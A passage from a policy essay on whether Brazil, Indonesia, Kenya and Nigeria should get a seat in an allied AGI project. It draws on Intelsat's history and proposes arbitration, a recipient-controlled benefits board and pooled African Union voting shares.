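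Developing countries got good service from Intelsat. In *INTELSAT*, an insider's account from the mid-1980s, Pelton reports that every user paid the same charges and that the real cost of service had fallen by about 95 percent since 1965. About half of the roughly 1,500 links between ground stations brought in less than a tenth of the revenue, but Intelsat kept them open. It also ran special programmes for places with little traffic. In Tonga, exporters who could negotiate by satellite got prices up to 30 percent higher. Pelton was defending Intelsat against its critics, so he had reason to choose flattering examples, but the number of users supports his account. Intelsat had 110 members at the time and served 170 countries and territories, so many places benefited without being members.

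More than 60 countries had joined by the time the talks opened in 1969, while the United States still had a guaranteed majority. This suggests they wanted the service more than votes. Some may also have joined because the first agreement promised them a part in writing the second.

Poorer members' votes in Intelsat gave them little protection once the United States changed its policy. In the 1980s it moved to approve private satellite systems outside Intelsat. More than seventy countries sent letters or diplomatic notes about it, according to Pelton, but the United States went ahead, and a private competitor launched its first satellite in 1988. Rich members later lost interest in Intelsat because the Cold War had ended and competition was pushing prices down in the markets they cared about. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, though a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, survived to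 preserve the commitment to serve every country.

### Where satellites and AGI differ

In 1964, the United States needed other countries' cooperation to run a global satellite network. Each country had to build a ground station or let someone else build one, and an international body allocated the radio frequencies, with one vote per nation. An AGI project needs no such permission from Kenya or Nigeria, so they would have less to bargain with than they had then.

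Sharing satellite technology was safer than sharing AGI would be. Each new Intelsat user added revenue and hardly any danger, and members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. An AGI project could not give new members the same access to its algorithmic secrets.

The prospects for renegotiation are worse too. Everyone at the 1964 talks expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington knew it would have to offer better terms eventually. The American lead in AGI might grow instead. MacAskill's draft follows Intelsat in leaving the permanent treaty until later, but by then the founders might not need anyone else's agreement. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects to become more dominant.

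### What the candidates have asked for

Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria have asked for a say in the rules for AI and for help to build their own systems:

- Brazil hosted the BRICS summit of July 2025, at which the leaders, including Indonesia's, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance.
- Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.
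- African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.
- Nigeria has backed a language model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English.

An allied project could provide the requested money, computing access and local-language models without making any of these states a member. If it accepted the demand for UN governance, it would no longer be an allied project.

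The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October 2026, shows how little Washington has offered so far. According to IANS, the signatories pledged to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing, and to support young scientists. Curry (2026), in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold*, points out that the text is one page long and contains no specific commitments. Indonesia, Argentina and Chile endorsed it, but Brazil, India and every African country were absent. Indonesia's signature shows that a BRICS member will join an American initiative that binds it to nothing specific, but not that Indonesia would accept American control over AGI.

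There is little direct evidence that inclusion changes acceptance. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg gave people in four countries descriptions of organisations with different qualities. Fair procedures and good results both increased acceptance. However, the study measured people's opinions of described organisations, and a government deciding whether to obey a training limit has more at stake. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI with experts from every region, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote shows that inclusive bodies are popular, but governments were not offered an exclusive alternative.

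### A seat that is more than a token

None of the four states passes the test for founding membership. Each would add people and networks to secure, and the project could buy whatever it needed from them. Receiving benefits without a seat would help their citizens more than holding a fifth of a percent of the votes, and Intelsat's early growth suggests that many governments would accept that arrangement.

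The founders could withdraw the benefits at any time, so the treaty should let a country that loses its good standing take the decision to independent arbitrators. Intelsat had an arbitration procedure, but no country had used it by the mid-1980s. Pelton took this as proof that its decisions were fair, though some governments may have doubted that they could win.

Recipients should also help run the reserve. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has ten board seats for donors and ten for recipient countries and civil society. When the board votes, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so recipients can block a plan they oppose even though they supply little of the money. A similar board could control the project's reserved dividends and model access without seeing any secrets.

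Critics could fairly call even this tokenism, because the founders would still decide what values the AI learns and when to deploy it. A seat is a token if its holder can never change an outcome. The International Monetary Fund came close to creating such a seat in 2024, when it added a third board member for sub-Saharan Africa without giving the region more votes.

A better answer is to let states pool their reserved shares. Africa's 54 countries would together hold about 2.5 percent of the equity, more than the 1.9 percent that the eight smaller founders would hold on average. MacAskill's draft already allows an "economic area" such as the EU to join as one member. If the African Union could do the same, and the treaty let reserved shares vote and count towards the 1 percent threshold, the Union would get a board seat without paying for it. Its members include many autocracies, so its vote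 would represent Africans imperfectly. But it would hold no model weights, no part of the key and no kill switch, and its 2.5 percent could decide a close vote once other states had bought shares.

The founders should write these rules into the first treaty, because they may have no reason to grant them after AGI.
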